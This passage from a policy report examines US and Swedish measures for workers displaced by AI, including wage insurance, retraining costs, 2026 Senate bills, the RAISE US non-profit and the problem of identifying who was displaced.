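Displaced people get nothing from the credit until they find work, and the amount then depends on how little they earn rather than how much pay they lost. The driver who becomes a forklift operator at $48,370 would get no credit if she had no children, even though her pay has fallen by almost a fifth. The credit would do more for the lowest-paid workers, including any whose wages fell because displaced workers competed for their jobs.

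### Who would pay, and what began in 2026

Typical TAA support cost about $22,500 a year for each person in training, including $7,500 for the course and $15,000 in income support. If 2 million truck drivers lost their jobs and half of them trained for two years, this support would cost about $22.5 billion a year, roughly 40 times the $540 million Congress gave TAA in 2022. Wage insurance at the old limit would cost at most $20 billion in total for all 2 million drivers, before counting any savings.

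By autumn 2026, Senate Democrats were proposing versions of Bill Gates's idea of taxing AI to help workers. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would use money from the technology industry to create an AI Horizon Fund for training and a stronger safety net. Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists supporters including the president of the Teamsters and a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

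Senator Ron Wyden's plan would raise money from an excise tax on data centres, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Blake reports that his draft bill includes "transition wages", which would give people displaced by technology up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain, though she also cites an account that puts the limit at two years. The bill would also set up a trial of tuition grants and an allowance for gig workers and others who don't qualify for unemployment benefit, and let ordinary benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. With the rate at 4.0%, about 7.7 million more people would have to be out of work to reach that threshold, so the longer benefits would help in a catastrophe but not in a slow decline. Republicans control the Senate, and Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to pass.

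Senator Chris Van Hollen would offer some people work instead of retraining. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) describes his plan for temporary paid jobs for the roughly 2 million long-term unemployed Americans. A public job provides income and recent experience, but it does not settle what the person does when it ends.

The largest new private scheme is RAISE US, a non-profit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, launched in June 2026. Its backers include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it started with more than $500 million and will begin in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. *RAISE US* (Constantin, 2026) calls it a $1 billion non-profit,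 though that figure may be its target. *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026) reports that the non-profit won further corporate funding in October.

Raimondo's reasons are close to Dimon's. She told Boak she was worried about unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". The group's plans also resemble the local approach Dimon preferred. It plans to work through states and employers instead of the federal government, and is looking at tax incentives for keeping people in work. The group is too new to have shown whether the people it helps end up earning more.

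Its budget is also small for the problem. The first $500 million comes to about $3,500 for each of the 142,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026. The companies that sell AI have an interest in voluntary schemes like this one, which cost them less than a tax would and may make a tax seem less necessary. Their interest doesn't justify refusing the money, but someone independent should measure the results.

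Sweden has a more established way of making employers pay. Under agreements with unions, employers fund job-security councils through a small levy on wages, and the councils' advisers can start helping workers before their jobs end. The OECD reported in 2015 that about 85% of displaced Swedish workers found a new job within a year, one of the best results among rich countries. Sweden's long notice periods and strong unions may also have contributed. Since 2022, mid-career Swedes have also been able to study for up to a year while receiving most of their pay, up to a limit, even if they haven't lost their jobs.

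Any American scheme for people displaced by AI would also need a way to identify them, a problem that weakened TAA. Hyman's study was possible only because different investigators gave similar workers different answers, which was unfair to the workers. AI's part in a layoff would be even harder to establish than that of imports. The Century Foundation has proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation, which would be quicker than investigating each firm but would need constant revision. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. That would cost more, but workers would not have to prove why they lost their jobs, and they need the same help whatever the cause.
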